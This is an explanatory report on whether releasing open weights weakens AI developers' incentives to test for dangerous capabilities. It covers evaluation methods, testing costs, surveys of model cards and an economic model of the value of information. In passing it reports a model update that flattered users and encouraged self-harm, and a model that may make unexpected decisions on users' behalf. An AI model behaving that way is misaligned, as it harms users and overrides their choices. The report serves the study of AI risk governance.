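# Whether open-weight release weakens developers' incentives to evaluate dangerous capabilities

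## Open-weight release and dangerous-capability testing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Before release, some developers of both kinds of model test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a biological weapon or do harm on a similar scale. Many open-weight models are released without a published test of this sort, and the manner of release may be part of the reason. A developer that gives its model away may have less to gain from learning what the model can do. It may also have more to lose if the model proves dangerous, because it cannot take the model back.

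### What a download gives away

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 116.8 billion of them. They fit in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't rebuild it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel therefore prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source" in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

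The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of model access, from none for outsiders to the free release of weights, data and code. The largest step is from an API (the programming interface through which users send requests to a hosted model) to downloadable weights. The company hosting the model can filter what API users send and receive, keep records, close accounts or replace the model at short notice. Someone with the weights can run the model without being monitored, retrain it on new material (fine-tuning), stop it from refusing harmful requests, and share copies.

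Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Much of the appeal of open weights comes from this same loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire.

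Many developers both offer hosted access to their models and publish weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, runs a chat service and an API and also releases weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. The hosted service brings in fees and suits customers who lack the hardware to run the models themselves. Published weights attract researchers and programmers, some of whom later become customers. A company can also give away one model and sell better ones. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI left important design details out of the gpt-oss documents, which protected the closed models it depends on for revenue. Sometimes the hosted service comes first. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, put its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart,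 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do to help cause severe harm, whereas a refusal test measures which requests it declines. A model can refuse every question about viruses and still contain the knowledge needed to answer them.

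Evaluators begin by choosing a harm and a person who might try to cause it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* treats the person as essential, because a capability is dangerous to the extent that it moves a particular actor closer to a particular harm. Developers are often vague about who this person is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve companies. The AI company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe anyone.

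The usual domains of dangerous-capability testing are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons (often grouped with radiological and nuclear ones), manipulation of people, and loss of control, where a model pursues its own goals against its operators' wishes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the ability to do AI research, which could speed up all the others.

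Zhang distinguishes automated tests, in which a model answers questions or works through a problem alone; red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker; and uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. The Virology Capabilities Test is an automated test of 322 questions that virologists wrote about problems in the laboratory. For cyberattacks, AISI uses short puzzles and "ranges", which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, contains about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

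The evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, since an attacker would do the same. They give it tools and repeated attempts, switch off filters where they can, and let it compute for longer. AISI showed in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap on computing changes how capable a model appears. With open weights, a thorough tester would also retrain the model as a hostile user might. Half-hearted elicitation always underestimates what a model can do, and the *Singapore Consensus* warns that most evaluations understate the worst case.

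A raw score means little without a baseline, which may be a person with a search engine, an expert, or another model. The choice of baseline can determine the conclusion before the test is run. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, the best American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the month before, reached step 11. Kimi K3 therefore looks well behind closed models but is a clear advance over open ones.

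Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, widen access in stages or hold the model back. Some companies decide in advance which test scores will trigger a response. For gpt-oss-120b, an internal advisory group at OpenAI reviewed the tests and concluded that the model stayed below the company's "High" level for biological and cyber risk, even after retraining meant to make it more dangerous.

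*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it can take to test for one dangerous capability. The trial examined the threat of a beginner trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that stood in for the real procedure. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had the leading models of the time, without safety classifiers. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without (6.6%).

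The trial found no evidence of uplift, but it is only weak evidence that there was none. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Elicitation was also incomplete, since 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to the model. By contrast, in a study that Zhang describes, novices with models answered biosecurity questions at a computer about four times as accurately as novices with a search engine. Neither result is strong evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

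### What testing costs

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research nonprofit whose staff helped to run it. METR estimates that creating a written test cost $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of some 2,400 biology questions. Running an existing test costs much less. At list prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the head of one testing company told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a tougher cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

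Whether such costs deter a developer depends on its budget. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. If an hour costs two dollars, that is about $4 million, and a trial like the one above would have added nearly 50%. For a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, the trial would barely change the total.

Shortages of skilled staff and time may limit testing more than money does. METR says a lack of skilled staff is the main obstacle to further trials, and that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year and tightening safeguards afterwards if the results are bad, but this works only where the developer can still change the model people are using. A developer about to publish weights must either wait for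 the results or release without them. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the gpt-oss release to allow more safety tests, as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reported. The weights appeared on 5 August, about three weeks late.

### Running, running well, publishing, acting

In testing for dangerous capabilities, a developer decides whether to run an evaluation, how well to run it, whether to publish the result, and whether to act on it. An incentive can affect one of these decisions without affecting the others, or encourage one while discouraging another. For example, a duty to publish results might tempt a developer to skip a test it expects to go badly.

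Meta's conduct in 2025 shows how easily observers confuse publishing evaluations with testing well. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models to date without publishing an assessment against its own written framework for judging dangerous capabilities. Meta had not promised in the framework to publish its assessments. It may have run every test the framework called for, run them well and released the models because the results were reassuring, or it may have done none of this. Outsiders could see only that it had published no assessment. It is just as possible for a developer to publish a long table of scores in a model card when each score comes from a weak test.

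### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that openness makes developers test less than they otherwise would. Testing this directly would require comparing a developer that publishes a model's weights with the same developer keeping the same model closed, and nobody can observe both. Evidence that open-weight developers test less than closed ones would be consistent with the claim but would not prove it, because the two groups also differ in size, in the laws that apply to them and in how advanced their models are. In mid-2026, AISI found the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. A developer in that position might test less, whether or not it published the weights, because others have already tested equally capable models.

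The weak form is that openness removes some reasons to test and adds others, so the net effect is uncertain and could differ among the four decisions. A developer that both hosts its models and releases their weights offers the closest thing to a fair comparison, and DeepSeek is a recent example. ChinaTechNews reports that under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, hosted service and weight release need separate approvals, and a model approved for hosting does not automatically qualify for weight release. At least on paper, openness adds a hurdle there. The policy is a statement of intent, though, and only later releases can show whether the second approval leads to more testing.

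Four features of open release might weaken the reason to test:

- Once the weights are public no result can bring them back, so much of the reason to go on testing ends on the day of release.
- Closed developers test partly to decide how strong their safeguards must be, and a test loses some of that use when any downloader can strip the safeguards out.
- A developer that cannot see how people use its model receives few of the warnings that would prompt it to test again.
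- Where developers compete on openness, each week of testing can cost them users, and each can argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of models already available.

Several pressures still encourage developers to evaluate open-weight models for dangerous capabilities. Released weights stay in circulation, so developers have reason to catch mistakes beforehand. Businesses that build on downloaded models are accountable to their own customers and may avoid developers known for carelessness. Anyone with the hardware can test public weights, so outsiders may find and report a danger that the developer missed. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, whether or not the weights are open. Elsewhere, American and Chinese rules and the prospect of lawsuits after a disaster add pressure, though its strength varies.

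## What open-weight developers have tested and published

Few open-weight models come with public evidence that the developer tested them in a way suited to open release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, and judged each family against four standards of their own. One family met all four, and most met none. The American policy institute RAND published the review as *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*.

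"PE" stands for proportional evaluation. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing practice developed largely around closed models and fails to account for the risks of downloadable weights, so they propose an approach that does. Their count therefore doesn't show how many developers skipped testing. The review also covers only open-weight models, so without a matching figure for closed ones, it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from openness.

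### What the documents contain

Casper and colleagues surveyed a smaller group of developers. They ranked organisations by total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, as of 15 October 2025, and selected the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year. They then searched the technical report or model card for each organisation's most-downloaded model for five safety techniques. Six of the ten documents mentioned curating the training data for safety, in anything from a few sentences (Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3) to a whole section (IBM's Granite 3.3). None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing copies after release. Only the document for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported a tampering test, in which the developer alters the model as a hostile user might and then measures what it can do.

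Of the five techniques, the tampering test is the closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation, but a developer can evaluate dangerous capabilities without running a tampering test. In its Gemma 3 report, Google used multiple-choice questions to test the models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, and concluded that they know little in those fields. Google did not report retraining the models to see whether their scores would rise, so Gemma 3 counts as a model without a tampering test.

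Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not imply that a developer did nothing, and they say the table is not a scorecard. The gaps could mean that developers don't use the techniques, that they use them without saying so, or that few good techniques exist yet. The last explanation has some merit for tampering tests, because the field has no standard procedure and results can change with the training data, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Still, OpenAI ran a tampering test in 2025 without a standard procedure.

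Choosing models by downloads also favors small ones, which are popular because they run on cheap hardware. One of the ten, LLaDA-8B, has about 8 billion parameters, and a tampering test of a model that small would probably have found little to worry about. The table from Casper and colleagues lists zero staged releases, but they looked for technical schemes, such as keeping part of a model on the developer's own server, and excluded ordinary beta testing. The table therefore doesn't show how many developers put a model on an API for a few weeks before publishing the weights.

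Several of these companies did spend money on safety. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia each released a companion model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. These filters suit businesses that want a well-behaved product, but a hostile user can leave them off. A company can release a filter for its paying customers and still have little reason to find out what its model would do without one.

A much larger survey suggests that the typical model card gives little detail about safety testing. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for terms related to safety. All but two models had a card. At least one term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared in 256 cards, and at least one related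 to information security appeared in 288. A card that contains such a term does not necessarily report a test. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often warned in general terms of harmful output without explaining how the developer had tested for it or under what conditions the model failed.

They also found that Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Someone who read only those documents would conclude that no policy existed. If a model card can omit a public policy, a blank on a card is weak evidence about what tests a company ran in private.

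### Leading releases in 2026

A developer can publish a lot about a model's abilities without addressing misuse, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. It released the model in July 2026 and describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The model card, *Kimi K3*, gives scores on 45 benchmarks covering coding, office work, research, vision and reasoning, but presents none of them as a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network.

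One of the 45, Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, comes close. Some of its 80 tasks are about cybersecurity. American competitors' models declined some of these, so the card records that Claude Fable 5 refused one task and passed 13 others to a weaker model. Moonshot evidently had results for Kimi K3 that bear on a dangerous capability, but the card gives only an overall score of 72.9, which doesn't show how the model did on the cybersecurity tasks.

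The card also includes PostTrainBench, which is relevant to a different dangerous capability, AI research, because it asks a model to improve a second model through training. Kimi K3 scored 36.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), adds that an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. A safety team would want to know both things, and Moonshot published them as selling points. When customers want a dangerous capability, a developer has a commercial reason to measure it, whether or not it releases the weights. That reason does not apply to capabilities customers don't want, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

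According to the launch post's list of limitations, the model may become unstable if a user switches to it halfway through a session, may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, and is less pleasant to use than the best American models. The second limitation touches on loss of control, though Moonshot's remedy is stricter instructions in the prompt. The list does not mention misuse. The card links to a longer technical report, so the post and the card alone can't establish everything that Moonshot tested. Businesses that get the model from another supplier may learn even less. NVIDIA's card for Kimi K3 lists the testing data and the properties of the tests as undisclosed.

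Three months later Moonshot changed its practice. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it announced that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability and planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Most of the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promotes the model's gains in areas such as coding, 3D modelling and financial research. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says that one section, unusually for a product launch, frankly describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and then reduced it before releasing the weights. Maier adds that nobody outside the company could check the figures until Moonshot released the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November.

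The surveys describe models from 2025 for most of the other leading developers. In the table below, the entries on tampering tests and training data come from Casper and colleagues, and the entry on Mistral, a French developer, comes from the 2025 report by Özcan and colleagues.

| Developer and model | What its documents contain |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 (2026) | No dangerous-capability results on the model card or in the launch post |
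| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | An account of measuring and reducing the ability to write exploits |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Tampering tests for biology and cyberattacks |
| Google, Gemma 3 (2025) | A short test of weapons-related knowledge; no tampering test |
| Nvidia, Nemotron Nano (2025) | A paragraph on curating training data; no tampering test |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (2025) | One to three sentences on curating training data; no tampering test |
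| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | No tampering test and nothing on curating training data for safety |
| Z.AI, GLM-4.5 (2025) | No tampering test and nothing on curating training data for safety |
| Mistral (2025) | A framework for moderating what users type in; no capability testing |

The 2025 rows may no longer hold. Moonshot's practice changed within three months. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 sets safety conditions for publishing its most capable weights. The American start-up Thinking Machines published an assessment of its open-weight model Inkling in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

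### Size, country, lag and company habit

Openness is only one possible reason why open-weight developers publish few dangerous-capability tests. Lack of money is another, but it explains less than one might expect. The survey by Casper and colleagues lists no tampering test for Google, Microsoft, IBM or Nvidia, any of which could easily afford a $1.9 million laboratory trial. Thinking Machines, a far smaller company, tested Inkling before release. Lack of money may well hold back university groups and the smallest companies, but it is a poor excuse for a developer that can afford to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even well-funded developers may have trouble finding skilled evaluators, however.

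The developer's country looks like a more promising explanation. In the same survey, all five American developers wrote at least a sentence about curating training data for safety. Of the five Asian developers, four Chinese and one South Korean, only Alibaba did. The survey found tampering tests from one American developer and no Asian ones. With five models on each side, the difference in data curation is suggestive, but the difference in tampering tests is almost worthless as evidence. The pattern still matters because the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, with Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron named as rare exceptions by RedMonk (2026), while the strongest closed models are American. Comparing leading open models with leading closed ones therefore also means comparing China with the United States.

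*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points out that in the summer of 2025, within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. All three companies' models were open-weight, so openness alone can't explain the difference. The companies' home countries might explain it, as might the fact that OpenAI already had a written framework, a testing staff and a reputation tied to both. DeepSeek and Alibaba may also have judged their models safe, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders have only the companies' word for it.

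Law is usually counted as part of a country's influence, but a legal explanation for less testing can also involve openness. The American government runs a voluntary programme for reviewing the risks of new models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the programme apparently leaves out both Chinese and American open-weight models. If so, a developer in the United States can avoid a government review by publishing the weights. Openness would then reduce testing through the law, and the government could end that effect by changing the programme. Other legal gaps are unrelated to openness. Chae and colleagues note that the EU and Californian duties to disclose safety risks apply mainly to models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively, and that many popular open-weight models fall below these thresholds.

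How far a model trails the frontier probably strongly affects how much its developer tests it, since a developer that is behind can leave the testing to those ahead. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with a weaker model also struggles to sell access to it, so it has more to gain from giving the model away. Openness and light testing could therefore be correlated even if neither caused the other.

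If lag is the main cause, testing should increase as the gap closes. Estimates of the gap have been shrinking. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at roughly 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task, according to the 2025 report by Özcan and colleagues. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put it at less than a year, and AISI's figure for cyber tasks in mid-2026 was 4 to 7 months. These estimates measure different things, so the trend is only rough. Moonshot's behaviour fits the prediction, since it published an account of its own tests of hacking ability with a model that Maier places near the frontier. But government scrutiny or public concern could also explain it. By October two governments had tested Moonshot's previous model, and AsiaOne describes growing public fear of AI-assisted hacking.

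Company habit has the most data behind it as an explanation, at least for what developers write down. Chae and colleagues found that the amount of safety language on a model card depended on which company wrote it. Cards from Meta and Google contained a lot, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained little. A computer comparison of the cards' wording also grouped them by company. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly a card covered safety and governance. Every model in the sample is open-weight, so openness can't explain why one company writes more than another. Openness could still reduce how much all of them write, but the sample can't show this because it includes no closed models.

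Part of this habit comes from open-source software, where programmers have long argued that public code becomes secure because many people inspect it. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) likewise argues that a broad community can examine open-weight models, find weaknesses and develop protections, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. A developer who sincerely believes this may see release as the start of serious testing. The belief would then lead the developer both to publish its weights and to test lightly beforehand, so it would be hard to say that the decision to publish had caused the light testing.

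### Open and closed models from the same company

Comparing the open and closed models of a single company holds its wealth, home country and many of its habits roughly constant, but the models themselves still differ. Companies tend to keep their best models closed, so the closed model usually warrants more testing even apart from how it is released.

OpenAI's record is evidence against the claim that openness discourages testing. The company introduced its tampering test for gpt-oss and had no comparable need to run one on a closed model. It also showed outside reviewers an early draft of the resulting paper, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. One reviewer, METR (2025), notes that the experiments covered two of the three risk categories OpenAI tracks, which leaves out AI self-improvement. METR reviewed the method and took no position on whether OpenAI should release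 the weights. Four months before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a closed model, without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

So in 2025 OpenAI published more about the dangers of an open model than about at least one of its closed ones. It is unclear how far this generalises. gpt-oss was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and it attracted scrutiny that a tenth release might not. A scandal over gpt-oss could also have damaged OpenAI's much larger closed-model business, which a developer that only publishes weights does not have.

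Google's record is weak evidence that open-weight models get less testing. For Gemma 3, Google reported a short test of weapons-related knowledge, while its reports on the closed Gemini models cover more kinds of danger. But Gemini is far more capable than Gemma, which would justify the difference whether or not Google published the weights. Keeping a model closed also didn't guarantee prompt reporting. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later.

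Alibaba's open and closed releases differ less in what they report. The company releases the weights of many Qwen models but keeps some of the strongest closed and sells access to them. Its announcement of the closed Qwen3-Max in September 2025 consisted mostly of benchmark scores, much like its announcements of open models. If openness were the main reason Alibaba doesn't publish more dangerous-capability tests, its closed models should come with noticeably more of them. The company's habits and the expectations of its home market seem likelier causes, although Alibaba may test its closed models thoroughly without publishing the results.

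Meta's practice changed while its models stayed open. In 2024 it reported trials in which people attempted cyberattacks, and planned chemical and biological ones, with and without Llama 3's help. In 2025 it published no assessment against its own framework. Something other than openness must explain the change, perhaps the pressure to catch up with competitors. Meta later turned to closed models, but over the same period its models grew more capable and the EU's testing duties came into force. If the closed models have fuller reports, either of those developments could be the reason.

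Kimi K3 may be the closest case to a single model released both ways, since Moonshot at first offered it only as a hosted service and published the weights later. If developers test more when they keep control of a model, the hosted launch should have come with more safety results than the weights did. Neither the launch post nor the later model card contained any, which is mild evidence against a large effect of openness on what Moonshot published. But Moonshot announced on the first day that the weights would follow, so it presumably planned its testing for an open release from the start. We therefore can't infer from the short hosted period what it would have done with a model it meant to keep closed.

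Test results can also influence whether a developer releases a model's weights. If OpenAI's extra tests of gpt-oss had gone badly, the company might have kept the model closed, and surveys would count it as one more closed model with thorough testing. If a careful developer tested all its models equally and released only the weights that passed, its most alarming results would all come from closed models. Outsiders would then see more evidence of danger, and perhaps more evidence of testing, for its closed models than for its open ones.

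## How permanent release changes what a test is worth to the developer

A test result is useful to a developer mainly when it can change what the developer does next. A company that hosts its model can act on a bad result at any time, but one that publishes the weights can act on it only before release. Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, and they usually conclude that irreversibility makes it more valuable to learn the facts first. Whether an AI developer has the same reason to learn them depends largely on how much of the harm it expects to bear itself.

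### Why a developer cannot recall weights

A developer that regrets a release can delete the weights from its Hugging Face page, which stops new downloads there. Deleting them doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere. Because copies spread beyond the developer's view, as Zhang notes, the developer can't list the copies it would have to recall.

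If the developer publishes a corrected version, most users may switch to it, but someone who wants the dangerous version will keep the old weights. Those weights can also become more dangerous after the developer has tested them, because people keep building better tools to run them with.

In practice, developers keep a little more control over very large models after release. Kimi K3 would take up about 1.5 terabytes if stored as compactly as gpt-oss-120b, so most people will use it through a hosting company. If Moonshot asked the hosting companies to drop the model and they agreed, most users would lose access. But a recall would most need to reach governments and well-funded criminal groups with their own hardware, and they would still have access.

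A closed release is more like the sale of a medicine. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) recounts how Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx from the world market in 2004, after a clinical trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. The result came too late for patients the drug had already harmed, but Merck could still stop selling it. The trial would have been worth much less if every patient had been able to copy the pills, because patients could have kept taking them after the withdrawal.

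### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. An owner who preserves the land this year can still build next year if the land turns out to be worth little as wilderness, but an owner who builds this year can't restore the land if it turns out to be precious. The chance to learn more therefore makes preserving the land more attractive without making building more attractive. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value "quasi-option value". The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year.

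The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises when an irreversible decision has uncertain consequences and the decision-maker can learn more before making it. Publishing weights fits this description as long as a test can reveal something, because a developer that waits can still publish later but cannot withdraw the weights once they are public.

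A developer can widen access to a model in steps, just as land can be developed one field at a time. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some standard conclusions need changing when the choice isn't simply between full development and none. Staged release is one such choice. A developer that hosts a model for a few weeks before publishing the weights earns something from it, learns how people use it, and can still stop.

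Zhang applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that developers must get their pre-release work right because nobody can recall weights. This is sound advice, but the wilderness argument is about what a decision-maker should do when counting the land's value to everyone. A company ordinarily counts its own gains and losses, so it may have little use for a warning about a disaster that would do it little harm.

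Another, simpler objection is that a test has no value for the release decision if the developer will publish the weights whatever the result, perhaps because its rivals are publishing theirs. This is true whether or not release is permanent.

### A worked example

These arguments are compatible, and calculating the value of information shows where each applies. That value is the expected payoff from choosing after seeing the test result, minus the best expected payoff from choosing without it.

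Suppose a developer earns 100 by releasing a model and nothing by withholding it. The model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is, releasing it causes harm of 10,000 with open weights but only 1,000 as a closed model, because the developer can withdraw a closed model once the harm becomes apparent. The developer bears a share *s* of the harm through lawsuits, fines or lost business, and other people bear the rest. The test for danger is free and always right. All these figures are invented, including the tenfold difference in harm.

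Writing *B* for the earnings from release, *p* for the chance of danger and *H* for the harm, the value of the test is:

*V* = (1 − *p*)*B* + *p* × max(*B* − *sH*, 0) − max(*B* − *psH*, 0)

The part before the last minus sign is the developer's payoff if it tests. It then releases a safe model and earns *B*, and releases a dangerous one only if *B* exceeds the developer's share of the harm. The part after the minus sign is its payoff if it doesn't test and must weigh *B* against the average harm.

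A developer that bears all the harm (*s* = 1) would earn 100 by publishing the weights untested, but its expected loss from harm would be 5% of 10,000, or 500. It would do better to withhold them and earn nothing. With a test, it can publish whenever the model is safe and earn 100 in 95 cases out of 100, so the test is worth 95. If the same developer kept the weights closed, its expected loss from harm would be only 50, so it would release the model untested and come out 50 ahead. A test would raise that gain to 95, so it is worth 45.

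| Share of harm borne | Open: payoff untested | Open: payoff with test | Open: value of test | Closed: payoff untested | Closed: payoff with test | Closed: value of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 95 | 95 | 50 | 95 | 45 |
| 5% | 75 | 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 97.5 | 97.5 | 0 | 99.75 | 99.75 | 0 |

At a share of 5%, the test is still worth 20 to the open developer, because it would pay 500 if it released a dangerous model and earn only 100. The closed developer would pay only 50, so it would release the model even after a bad result, and the test is worth nothing to it. At a share of 0.5%, the open developer would also pay only 50, so it too would release a model it knew to be dangerous.

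The open developer has a reason to test once it bears more than 1% of the harm, because its share of the harm then exceeds its earnings. The closed developer reaches that point at 10%. Below 1%, the test is worthless to both. Between 1% and 10%, only the open developer has a reason to test, and above 10% the test is worth more to the open developer than to the closed one. With a perfect test, then, permanence either strengthens the incentive to test or leaves it at zero. The claim that open release weakens the incentive must therefore depend on some factor not included here.

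Lower earnings could partly explain an open developer's weaker incentive to test, since giving weights away may earn less than selling access. If an open release earned 20 instead of 100, a test would be worth only 19 to an open developer that bore all the harm, compared with 45 to its closed counterpart. Without a test, though, this open developer would withhold the weights, so a weak incentive to test doesn't always lead to an untested release.

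A company's size also matters, since it can't lose more than it has. Suppose the developer is worth 800 and is legally liable for all the harm its model causes. A dangerous release would cost it 800 whether the model was open or closed, because the harm would bankrupt it either way. The test would be worth 35 in both cases. Permanence may therefore hardly change what a test is worth to a small company facing a very large disaster.

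The value of the test is also the most a developer would pay for it. Suppose each unit stands for $100,000, so release earns $10 million and the worst harm is $1 billion. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, at $1.9 million, would cost 19 units. If such a trial gave a perfect answer, it would be barely worth the cost to an open developer bearing 5% of the harm, while a closed developer bearing the same share wouldn't pay anything for it.

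Tests take time as well as money, and permanent release makes that delay a reason not to test, because only an open developer has to hold back its release until the result arrives. If waiting costs the open developer 10 in lost earnings, then at a share of 5% it can expect 85.5 if it waits for the result and 75 if it publishes at once, so it gains 10.5 by waiting. If waiting costs more than about 21, it does better to publish untested.

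In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) explains that economists have used "option value" for two different quantities. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. For the delay considered here, it is 20.5, because a developer that waited and then published without a test could expect only 65. The net benefit of waiting, which investment theorists measure, is 10.5, and this is the figure that matters to a developer deciding whether to postpone a launch. Irreversibility can therefore make a test very informative without making it worth the delay.

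### Developers that have already committed to release

A developer that will publish the weights whatever the test shows gains nothing from testing, even if it bears all the harm (*s* = 1). It expects to lose 400 whether or not it tests, because it has given up the option of withholding the weights to avoid the loss.

Few commitments are that firm. A company that has promised weights in advance, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, can still break the promise and accept some damage to its reputation, or postpone the release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Suppose that breaking a promise to publish would cost the open developer 200, and that it bears 5% of the harm. It would still withhold a dangerous model, because releasing it would lose 400 on net. The test would be worth 10, half of what it was worth before the promise. An early announcement therefore reduces the value of a test, but eliminates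 it only when breaking the promise would cost the company at least as much as the disaster would.

Governments have not clearly told developers which test results should stop a release. Zhang notes that the British and American governments have both recognised restrictions on publishing weights as one of the strongest available safeguards. But there is no settled procedure for deciding when a result is bad enough to justify them. Without one, a developer can treat almost any result as acceptable, so a test is worth more to a developer that has decided beforehand what result would stop it from releasing. OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, as Zhang summarises them, suggested that the release could add some new biological capability, but OpenAI judged the danger to be below its own threshold and published the weights.

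### When a developer would prefer not to know

In the example so far, a free test can't leave the developer worse off, because the developer can ignore the result. Strategic ignorance becomes attractive when the developer can't ignore the result, because knowing it brings burdens or duties that not knowing would have avoided.

Suppose a developer must withhold the model if the test result is bad. At a share of 0.5%, the open developer can publish untested and expect 97.5. If it tests, it earns 100 when the model is safe and nothing when it is dangerous, for an average of 95. The test is now worth minus 2.5, so a purely self-interested developer would refuse it even if it were free.

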